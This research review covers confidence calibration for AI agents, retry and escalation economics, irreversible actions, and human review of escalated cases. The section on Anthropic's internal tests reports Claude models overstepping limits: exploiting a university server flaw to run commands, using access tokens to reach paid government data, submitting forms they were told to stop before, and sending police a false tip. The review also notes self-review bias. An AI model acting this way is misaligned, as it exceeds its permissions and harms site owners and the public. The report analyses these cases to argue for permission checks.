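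After each action, the agent states its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the task will succeed. When the task ends, every step gets the same label Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With the stated confidence c rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each step then earns the Brier reward

1 − (c − Y)²

The average reward is highest when the agent's stated confidence equals its true chance of success, as with the similar reward for single answers. An agent with a 30% chance of success gets an average reward of 0.79 if it states 0.3, but only 0.43 if it states 0.9. The exact formula made little difference. On WebShop, six confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training with no reward for accurate confidence gave 0.56.

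In the first set of experiments, the model learned from recorded runs of its untrained version, one per game, rather than by acting in the environments itself. The table gives the AUROC for predicting from a single step whether the run would succeed.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
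| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Stated confidence after training, adjusted for step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token probabilities before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |

Training improved the stated confidence. The most confident tenth of steps came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But successful runs were rare, so even among the most confident 5% of steps in ALFWorld, only 31% came from successful runs.

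The third row weakens the result further. A simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failed run. An agent could therefore get a good AUROC just by lowering its confidence as the run continues.

The fourth row shows the results after a statistical adjustment for step number and length. The same adjustment brings the untrained model's confidence close to chance in all three environments, so training added some information. The gain is largest on WebShop, but that test included only about 20 steps from successful runs. The unadjusted AUROC there is 0.850, with a 95% range of 0.77 to 0.91.

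The last row uses a measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible tokens, which takes almost no compute. In ALFWorld, this measure ranked steps better before training than the model's stated confidence did afterwards. Training lowered the measure's AUROC to 0.66 in ALFWorld and to below chance in TextWorld and WebShop. An operator with access to token probabilities should therefore test them before doing any training.

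An operator could get some of the benefit without a confidence score by sending any run that passes 15 steps to a person. But this rule gives no warning in the first few steps, when a confidence score is most valuable because the agent hasn't yet spent much time or done anything irreversible.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Hathidara then trained the agent live in ALFWorld, where it made six attempts at each training task and learned from its own results. Over the first three steps, where step number alone predicts nothing, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the version of the reward. A control agent, trained only to write its confidence in the right format, reached 0.708. The training didn't noticeably change the agent's success rate, which stayed at about 20%.

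The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 after training, but as Hathidara acknowledges, much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts could continue for up to 30 steps. The agent's average confidence was 0.475 before training and between 0.08 and 0.16 afterwards. Always stating the average success rate would give a Brier score of about 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the four trained agents. In the first three steps, the trained agents did slightly better than always giving that average would.

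The live experiment included several attempts at each test task, so Hathidara could separate two abilities that a single AUROC combines: recognising which tasks are hard, and telling which attempts at the same task will succeed.

| AUROC over the first three steps | Before training | After training (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| All steps together | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Comparing different tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
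| Comparing attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

Before training, the agent was already good at ranking tasks by difficulty. Training seems to have made it slightly better, although only one of the four versions improved by more than chance could explain. The trained agent also identified hard tasks sooner. In one check of 64 tasks, the untrained agent gave a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step every time. After training, the first-step AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70.

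The agent's ability to compare attempts at the same task did not detectably improve. Hathidara had chosen this measure in advance as the main test, and no version passed it. The comparison used at most 20 tasks with both successes and failures, so it could have missed a modest gain. In TextWorld, the trained agent got better at comparing attempts during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Hathidara couldn't establish that the confidence reward had caused the early gain.

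Suppose an agent tries six times to put a clean mug in a cupboard and fails four times. Its confidence score may show that the task is hard, but it is little help in deciding which attempts to stop. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which tasks to give the agent than for interrupting it partway through.

The score isn't reliable enough to replace review, even for choosing tasks. Between 56% and 66% of the most confident tenth of early steps led to success, compared with 49% before training. Within that tenth, higher confidence didn't reliably mean a better chance of success, so raising the threshold further might not remove the remaining failures.

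### Reading the whole run

A score can use more evidence if it is computed after the agent has finished. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 numbers from the token probabilities of a complete run. These describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, what they look like at the beginning and end, and how many steps the agent took. A simple formula, much like Platt scaling but with many inputs, turns the 48 numbers into a probability of success.

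The formula is deliberately simple because graded runs are expensive to collect. With 100 to 400 graded runs, it had a lower average error than neural networks, and its results varied much less. The table compares the formula with the agent's stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam. Agents answered the questions by writing and running code.

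| | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| ECE, whole-run score | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, whole-run score | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell by 95% while the AUROC rose by only 0.03. As in Hathidara's live experiment, the score probably reflects mainly the fact that the agent usually fails. The AUROC rose more on the other two sets, but some of that gain may come from run length, since the 48 numbers include the number of steps.

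The success labels are also imperfect. A language model graded the runs, and it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. Up to one label in ten may therefore be wrong, which makes the score hard to use when the error limit is 5%.

A score computed after a run ends is still useful for a research summary that nobody has read, but it is too late for a payment the agent has already made. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the same method to unfinished runs. The method would still need token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release. An operator with few graded runs might be able to start with a formula trained on other tasks. One such formula had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods tested on GAIA, a set of difficult agent tasks left out of its training.

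### When the request is unclear

An agent may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, as when a user asks for a shirt without giving a size. A single confidence score mixes the two. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompted agents to give separate scores at each step for their confidence in the action and their uncertainty about what the user wants. If the uncertainty score was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask the user for clarification.

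Matsnev tested five models on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the requests lacked important details. On average, the separate score helped the agents ask at the right times, but the models differed widely. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the unclear shopping requests, up from 30% when it gave only one score. GPT-5.1 asked about 10.5%, up from 8.5%. Its decisions about when to ask were right 44% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

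The best threshold also depended on the model. When the threshold was raised from 0.25 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 went from asking questions on 62% of unclear household tasks to 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked questions on 98% at both levels. The models were instructed in the prompt to apply the threshold themselves, which other experiments have found unreliable.

Giving the extra number may also distract the agent from the task. Average task success fell from 28.6% with the basic confidence prompt to 27.0% with both numbers and a record of earlier scores. GPT-5.1's success fell much more, from 32% to 19%, on REAL, a set of tasks on copies of 11 real websites. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on what to do next.

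The agents were overconfident in their actions throughout. For GPT-5.1, the ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across methods and environments. Even so, confidence often ranked successful tasks above failed ones. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.86 on WebShop and 0.85 on ALFWorld, but only 0.42 on REAL, which is worse than chance. The AUROC on REAL rose to 0.71 when the agent could see its earlier confidence scores. Each result comes from about 100 tasks, so an operator would need to test the ranking on the websites the agent will use.

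Run length can also make confidence scores look more informative than they are. Matsnev multiplied the confidence scores from all the steps in a run, which gave an AUROC of 0.91 in ALFWorld with the basic prompt. Replacing every confidence score with a random number gave 0.92, and using one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96. A developer who saw only the first figure might think the agent could tell when it was failing, even though the number of steps predicted failure better.

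### How much carries over to current models

Lin and colleagues found the same problem in agent runs by four models, with up to 50 steps per run. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number did. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in later steps, because short runs contribute only early steps. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately at fixed points, such as after 10, 20 and 30 steps, and reporting how many runs are still going at each point.

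These warnings probably apply to current agents, since the effect of run length appeared both in Hathidara's small model and in GPT-5.1. Hathidara's figures are less likely to apply to them. The largest model in that work had 14 billion parameters, and its AUROC rose only from 0.697 to 0.729, a difference that chance could explain. The 7-billion-parameter agent completed about 20% of its ALFWorld tasks, while GPT-5.1 completed 57.5% with Matsnev's basic prompt. GPT-5.1 now has successors. A confidence of 0.1 may be accurate for an agent that usually fails but would be far too low for one that usually succeeds.

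Some evidence suggests that stronger models can also rank tasks by difficulty. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra ranked open conjectures better than chance, although it was far too confident overall. It is still unclear whether such models can recognise a failing attempt. The conjecture test compared different problems, and Matsnev ran each task only once per method, so neither study can distinguish a hard task from a bad attempt. Testing this would require a current model to make repeated attempts at tasks it sometimes completes.

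### Reviewing its own work

An agent can also review its work after finishing, and the evidence on this is more recent. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) found that none of six recent models met the standard expected of employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

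Self-review can be useful despite this preference. If a model overrates all its own work by the same amount, its ranking of that work stays the same, and an operator can correct for the bias by using graded cases to set the threshold. The preference does more harm when the model compares its work with someone else's. An agent choosing between its own draft and a colleague's correction may keep the worse one, so it shouldn't make that choice alone.

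Greater ability doesn't seem to remove the bias. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and sometimes more so. The size of the effect may depend on the task. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) reports that models judging stories only slightly favoured stories written by their own model family.

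Self-review can also find real faults without improving the work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents spent up to six days on unpublished research questions and reviewed their own drafts. On one paper, ten rounds of self-review produced mostly "weak reject" verdicts and no recommendation to accept, while human experts rejected the paper outright. The agents found many of the same problems as the experts but largely failed to fix them, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of their review tools.

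A larger test at Carnegie Mellon University found similar faults. According to the business site Inc. Russia, nine AI systems wrote 135 papers on 15 open scientific problems, and none met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. The most common faults included weak self-checking and recording a problem instead of solving it. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, including its own. Only 21 passed its check for scientific integrity, and 11 of those were its own. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so its lead may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

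## When should an agent retry, switch models or ask a person?

When an agent's attempt fails, the operator can let it try again, pass the task to a stronger model or ask a person. The best choice depends on each option's cost and its chance of success, which can be much lower after a failure than before it. The calculation is simplest when a reliable check shows whether an attempt has worked, as when an agent writes a program and tests show whether it runs correctly.

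### When a check can catch failures

Let a be the cost of one attempt, including the check, and h the cost of having a person do the task. Suppose that the person always succeeds and that a failed attempt does no damage. Going straight to the person costs h. An attempt with probability p of success costs a, plus h whenever it fails, so the agent should try when

a + (1 − p) × h < h, or equivalently p > a / h

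If an attempt costs $1 and a person costs $10, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify the attempt. The thresholds for acting without review were much higher because nothing caught a wrong answer before someone relied on it.

Each failure weakens the case for retrying, because it is evidence that the task may be beyond the agent. If the chance of success never changed, a task worth trying once would be worth retrying until the agent succeeded. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at half its tasks and no chance on the other half. The table shows what happens with 1,000 of these tasks.

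| Attempt | Tasks left that the agent can do | Tasks left that it can't do | Successes | Chance of success | Total cost if a person then takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 500 | 450 | 45% | $6,500 |
| Second | 50 | 500 | 45 | 8% | $6,600 |
| Third | 5 | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% | $7,060 |

Giving every task to a person would cost $10,000. The first attempt is well worth making, but the second has only an 8% chance of success, below the 10% that would make it worthwhile. The agent should try once and hand the task to a person if that fails.

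Five attempts would complete just under 50% of the tasks. An operator who knew only the overall success rate of 45% might expect them to complete 95%, by assuming that the rate applied to every attempt. To avoid this mistake, the operator can check how often second attempts succeeded on past tasks where the first attempt failed.

A confidence score could help too, since agents are better at recognising hard tasks than at recognising failing attempts. If a score identified the impossible tasks perfectly, the agent could skip them and keep retrying the rest. The total cost would fall from $6,500 to about $5,560, of which $5,000 would still pay people to do the tasks the agent can't do.

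### What cheaper models change

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of about 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites another study in which the cost fell about 3-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 24-fold on another.

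At Epoch's rate, a $1 attempt would cost about 8 cents a year later, and a/h would drop from 0.10 to 0.008. A second and a third attempt would then both be worth making. If the price fell 5-fold instead, a/h would be 0.02 and the agent should stop after two attempts.

The extra attempts save less than you might expect from the price cut. At 8 cents each, the second attempts save about $410 across the 1,000 tasks and the third attempts about $6. The total cost can't fall below the $5,000 for the impossible tasks, however cheap the attempts become. Only an agent that can do more of the tasks would reduce that sum. Some of the cost of each attempt may not fall at all, such as the cost of a clerk spending a minute checking whether it worked.

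### When no reliable check exists

Nobody can run a contract summary to see whether it works. A system might instead accept the first attempt whose confidence passes a threshold. Suppose each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing. If the agent makes five independent wrong attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

Retrying therefore weakens the threshold, even though its value stays the same. The next table uses the same 1,000 tasks but replaces the reliable check with this threshold, on the assumption that right answers always pass.

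| Attempt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 450 | 28 | 6% |
| Second | 43 | 24 | 36% |
| Third | 4 | 23 | 85% |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 21 | 98% |

By the third attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are ones the agent can't do, so most of the answers that pass the confidence threshold are wrong. A threshold that worked well on first attempts may be far too low for later ones. The operator should test the whole process on graded cases, including retries, and grade the final answer. A stricter threshold also helps. If each wrong attempt has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five independent wrong attempts passes is about 5%.

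In practice, attempts are seldom independent. If an agent misreads the same clause every time, its answers will tend to pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one wrong answer passes stays close to 5%. With five attempts at 5% each, that chance can't exceed 25%. The limit no longer holds if the agent sees its score and rewrites the answer to raise it, because a wrong answer may then be much more likely to pass. When the operator can run five attempts, comparing their answers is usually safer than taking the first one that passes.

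### New information and plain repetition

A retry is more likely to succeed when the agent has learned something from the failure. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, distinguishes feedback from outside the model, such as a tool's output or a reference source, from feedback the model generates itself. An agent that reads the error message from a failed test gets outside feedback, but an agent that is only told to reconsider its answer does not.

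Outside feedback can make an attempt worthwhile even when it will probably fail. Suppose a first attempt has a 5% chance of success, but its error message raises the chance on the second attempt to 60%. With the same costs as before, an agent following the a/h rule would skip the first attempt, because 5% is less than 10%. Yet making up to two attempts and then calling a person costs $5.75 on average, compared with $10 for calling the person immediately. The rule is based only on the next attempt's chance of success, so it works when each failure lowers that chance, but it can make the agent stop too early when a failure provides useful information.

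The evidence on revision without outside feedback is mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then revise their answers. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

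The result depends on how often revision corrects a wrong answer (the recovery rate, R), how often it spoils a right one (the harm rate, H), and the accuracy A of the first answers:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if A is below R / (R + H). Two of Zhang's cases have the same recovery rate, but revision raises accuracy in one and lowers it in the other.

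| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 381 (35.0%) | 122 (35.0%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19.1%) | 159 (5.4%) |
| Accuracy after revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| First-answer accuracy above which revision does harm | 65% | 87% |

The larger model turned a much smaller share of its right answers into wrong ones, but it started with so many right answers that it lost more of them than it gained. The same problem could affect any agent that is already right most of the time.

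The smaller model's gain may not all come from self-correction. In another of Zhang's tests, about half of a reasoning model's first attempts reached their length limit before finishing. When that happens, a second pass may help just by letting the model write more.

The wording of a request to revise an answer also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to revise the same BoolQ answers, and average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral request. When the instructions pushed more forcefully for a change, the models made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

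An operator could instead ask for a revision only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained small programs to decide when to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model always revised and 86.0% with selective revision. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on Corr2Cause, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats the selective results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the test cases were fully separate from those used to tune the programs.

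Plain revision may be less useful for stronger models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, possibly because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to fix. The comparison used old models, including GPT-3.5, so the pattern may not hold for current agents.

Self-criticism looks more useful when it is combined with a majority vote. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a model makes several attempts at a problem, criticises and repairs each one, and then chooses the most common answer. The paper reports that the repairs add useful evidence beyond what the extra attempts provide. The other attempts can also outvote one bad revision.

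### Switching to a stronger model

When a retry isn't worth its cost, switching to a stronger model may be. In the example with 1,000 tasks, suppose a stronger model costs $3 per attempt and succeeds on 40% of the tasks that the first model failed. That is above the 30% that a $3 attempt needs to break even. Passing the 550 failed tasks to the stronger model costs $1,650 and leaves 330 for a person, for a total of $5,950 instead of $6,500. The 40% must be measured on tasks that the first model failed, because the stronger model's success rate on all tasks would probably overstate it.

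This arrangement is a cascade. Without a reliable check, the cheaper model's confidence decides which cases go to the stronger one. If the cheaper model costs s per case and the stronger one L, and the cascade passes on a share d of the cases, then it saves money when

s + d × L < L, or equivalently 1 − d > s / L

The cascade therefore saves money only if the share of cases that the cheaper model keeps exceeds its price divided by the price of the more expensive model. Whether it also keeps its accuracy depends on how well the confidence score identifies the cheaper model's errors.

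Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, trained small models to produce a better score for this purpose. The researchers first recorded the small model's answers to training questions. They then added one special token after each right answer, meaning "confident", and another after each wrong answer, meaning "unconfident", and trained the model to predict these tokens. They blocked the model from learning the wrong answers themselves. The confidence score is

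confidence = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident))

If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.08, the score is 0.90.

The researchers tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four question sets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and medicine (MedQA). These models passed low-scoring questions to a model with 70 billion parameters, and the researchers varied the share passed on between 0% and 100%. The trained score consistently gave better results than random routing or four other scores, including stated confidence and ordinary token probabilities. It also did better at rejecting multiple-choice questions from which the researchers had removed the right answer, although it had not been trained on any. But the small models were trained on questions from the same sets as the test, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

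A cascade with an untrained score did less well on medical questions. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) combined Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One of the two models judged whether the small model's answer was right, and the confidence score was the probability of its "yes", recalibrated on 100 graded cases. The table shows how much more accuracy the cascade gained per unit of extra cost than it would have gained by passing on questions at random.

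| Model that judges the answer | ARC-Easy (school science) | ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | MedQA (US medical exams) | MedMCQA (Indian medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | −4% ± 17 | −5% ± 12 | −14% ± 9 | −5% ± 9 |
| Large model | +118% ± 16 | +38% ± 14 | +6% ± 10 | −4% ± 9 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. On the school questions, having the large model judge the answers saved more than it cost, because judging an answer costs much less than writing a new one. On the medical questions, the cascade had no clear cost advantage over random choice. Tang and Chen cite the study as evidence that a cascade gains little when it relies on the same confidence signal.

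In a second experiment, Fanconi and van der Schaar added a simulated human expert and let the system adjust its thresholds whenever the expert supplied an answer. Over 1,000 questions, this cascade had a lower combined penalty for errors, computing and referrals than either model alone on MedMCQA and both school sets, but not clearly on MedQA. The system decided when to call the expert by how uncertain its confidence estimate was, not by the confidence itself, so it could return an answer with a confidence of 0.3 if that estimate was precise.

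These results come from very small models, so they don't rule out useful cascades in medicine. Kondadadi and Ortega's clinical-text cascades improved accuracy, and Chuang and colleagues beat random routing on MedQA with a score trained on the model's own mistakes.

Savings elsewhere vary widely. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tests cascades of models that screen text for harmful content. One cascade, with models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, cost 55% less to run than the larger model alone and came within one percentage point of its accuracy. If cost is proportional to size, running the small model on every input accounts for 25 points of the remaining 45%, so the large model processed about a fifth of the inputs. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (Zhang, Mehradfar and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to train a router that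 picks a model before either one answers. Reaching the same target on a set of conversation tasks cost $3.74 with this router and $4.06 with random routing, a saving of 8%.

### Human callers for Meta's Muse

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can telephone US businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote. In September 2026, Meta tested a feature that let Muse hand a request to a trained contractor, who made the call instead. The company enabled the feature for half of its employees, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers succeeded in 95% to 98% of calls in some tests, a higher rate than the AI's. The report doesn't give the AI's rate.

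One employee found that his insurance company kept hanging up on AI callers. If the same agent called again, it would probably fail, and so would a stronger model that identified itself as an AI. A person could get through, so after one such failure it makes sense for the agent to ask a person to call.

Meta hasn't published what makes its AI agent Muse hand a call to a person. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reported that it was unclear when or how often this happened, so the test isn't evidence that a confidence score is a good way to decide when to hand over a call.

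Besides wages, using a person raises privacy concerns. Some employees learned only after the call that a human had made it, and they worried about what they had told Muse, assuming no person would see it. The vice-president admitted that Meta should have disclosed the arrangement properly and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. A Meta spokesperson said employees' response was overwhelmingly positive and any public version would come with proper disclosures. A system that may pass private information to a contractor should tell the user beforehand, and the user may prefer to have an AI try again or to let the task fail.

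Earlier agents used people in similar ways. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, describes Google's Duplex, which booked tables by telephone and could signal a human operator when it detected that it couldn't finish a call. In 2019, people started about a quarter of the calls, and 15% of those the AI started needed human help, so a person took part in about 36% of all calls. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, instead handed control back to the user when it got stuck. This avoids showing the task to a stranger, but the user has to finish the work.

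### Being likely to succeed and being permitted to act

The retry rule compares costs and chances of success, so it doesn't determine whether an agent is allowed to take an action. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during internal tests and other internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. In most cases, a model couldn't finish its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

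In one test, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used the flaw to run its own commands, and completed the calculations. Nobody had given the model permission to run commands on that server. By the retry rule alone, this was still a good second attempt, because the error had given the model new information, another try took little effort, and the method worked. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.99 that the method would work would not have given the model permission to use it.

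In two other cases, Claude Mythos 5 reached public data that government agencies charge for by using access tokens that their websites send to visitors' browsers. It was less clear here whether the model had permission, since the sites handed out the tokens. An agent unsure whether it may use such a token needs an answer from someone with the authority to decide. A more capable model can't give that permission, and neither can a contractor whose job is to finish the task.

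The operator should therefore have software check whether the agent is allowed to take an action, and only then use the confidence score or retry rule to decide whether the action is worth trying. A list of forbidden actions may leave gaps. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer because it would have blocked the form unless someone had approved it.

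Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. An agent should stop early on such tasks, but training that rewards only completion can teach it to look for a way around the obstacle. Anthropic is removing or correcting training environments that reward such workarounds, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company also acknowledged that training alone may not be enough, and it suspended live internet access for its internal tests and added tools that detect and block this behaviour. The tools blocked every reported case, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how well the tools would handle new ones.

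Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. The company didn't measure how often its models act this way, and the cases don't show whether other companies' agents do so more or less often.

### Actions that can't be undone

The retry rule assumed that a failed attempt costs only the price of the attempt. Sending a payment to the wrong person or deleting the only copy of a file can do lasting damage. If a failure causes damage worth D, and a person must still do the task afterwards, the agent should try when

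p > (a + D) / (h + D)

With an attempt at $1 and a person at $10, the required chance of success rises quickly with the damage.

| Damage from a failed attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| $10 | 55% |
| $100 | 92% |
| $1,000 | 99% |

An operator could set a very high confidence threshold for such actions, but showing that a score is reliable at 99% takes hundreds of graded cases without an error. Damage to someone else is also hard to estimate. The false tip cost Anthropic almost nothing to send, but it could have taken police time away from a real investigation. The police department's system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it more than two months later, and the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

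The agent may also not realise that an action is final. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the last step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. High confidence in each click would not have prevented this, because the model was wrong about what the click would do. Repeating an action can also add to the damage. For example, an agent might pay twice because the first payment produced no clear receipt.

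Irreversible actions therefore need a fixed rule that applies regardless of the confidence score. The agent can prepare a payment or a form, but software outside the model holds it until a person approves the exact contents. OpenAI's Operator similarly required human involvement in higher-risk actions. If approving everything would take too long, whoever runs the agent can make more actions reversible, for example by holding small payments for an hour so the customer can cancel them.

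A practice copy of a website also lets an agent make mistakes safely, provided the agent can't reach the real site by accident. An unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model mistakenly closed it. The software should have blocked the real form whenever the copy was unavailable.

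## Do reviewers catch the errors that are sent to them?

Researchers usually test an escalation system by simulation. They collect decisions from people and from the model on the same past cases, then use the person's decision wherever the model would have abstained. This assumes that people decide escalated cases as well as they would without the AI. Experiments with real reviewers suggest this assumption is too optimistic.

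Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it, alone or together, and they need different treatments. A conventional machine-learning model, not a language model, scored every patient from 0 to 100 for each disease.

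Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions. The other 134 saw a version that withheld 28 of the 135 predictions and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers picked those 28 using the known diagnoses, and about one in ten of the withheld predictions was right. The table covers only decisions about these 28 predictions.

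| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Compared with working without AI, clinicians gave unneeded treatments at about the same rate when the predictions were withheld, but they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments. They missed 42 of every 100 treatments that patients needed, instead of 31. Jabbour and colleagues warn that in this illness, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

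The accuracy figures are less certain. Clinicians' treatment decisions were correct 62% of the time without AI (95% range 47% to 75%), 50% with the predictions shown (36% to 65%) and 55% with them withheld (40% to 69%), and these ranges overlap heavily. In a statistical model that allowed for differences among clinicians and among patients, the fall from 62% to 50% was significant but the fall to 55% was not. The paper doesn't report a significance test for the gain from 50% to 55% when the predictions were withheld.

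The rise in missed treatments was significant, but the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste may have contributed. Only the comparison between the two groups with AI was randomized, and those groups missed almost the same share of needed treatments. Withholding wrong predictions instead of showing them therefore seems to have prevented unneeded treatments but not missed ones. An ordinary confidence score would probably do worse, because it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

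### Why did the clinicians miss more treatments?

Clinicians may have read the message as a hint that the patient didn't have the disease. To prevent this, the researchers made them pick the message's correct meaning from three options before continuing, but some may have forgotten it or not applied it. If clinicians had taken the message as a "no", they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI. The rate of unneeded treatment hardly changed, but its 95% range (19% to 68%) was wide enough that a real fall is possible.

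The visible predictions may also have drawn attention away from the hidden ones, since people tend to judge things more likely when they come to mind easily. Patients with a withheld prediction had almost two visible ones on average. The study can't test this explanation because it had no group in which the model withheld every prediction. In a wildlife-conservation study by Bondi and colleagues, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, the AI showed either its whole output or nothing, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

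Deferral may also make a case seem harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated difficulty at 1.17 on average without AI and 1.27 when the model deferred. This change is small, and it doesn't explain why doubt would lead to fewer treatments rather than more.

Familiarity with decision-support tools seems to matter more than length of training. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The rise was about the same for physicians as for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. Tiredness alone should have affected experienced and inexperienced users alike, so the gap between them is evidence that tiredness isn't the full explanation. However, the study was too small to test the difference between these groups, and the experienced users were also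 older and more often physicians. Training clinicians to use the tool might help, but the study did not test that.

### When reviewers can see the AI's answer

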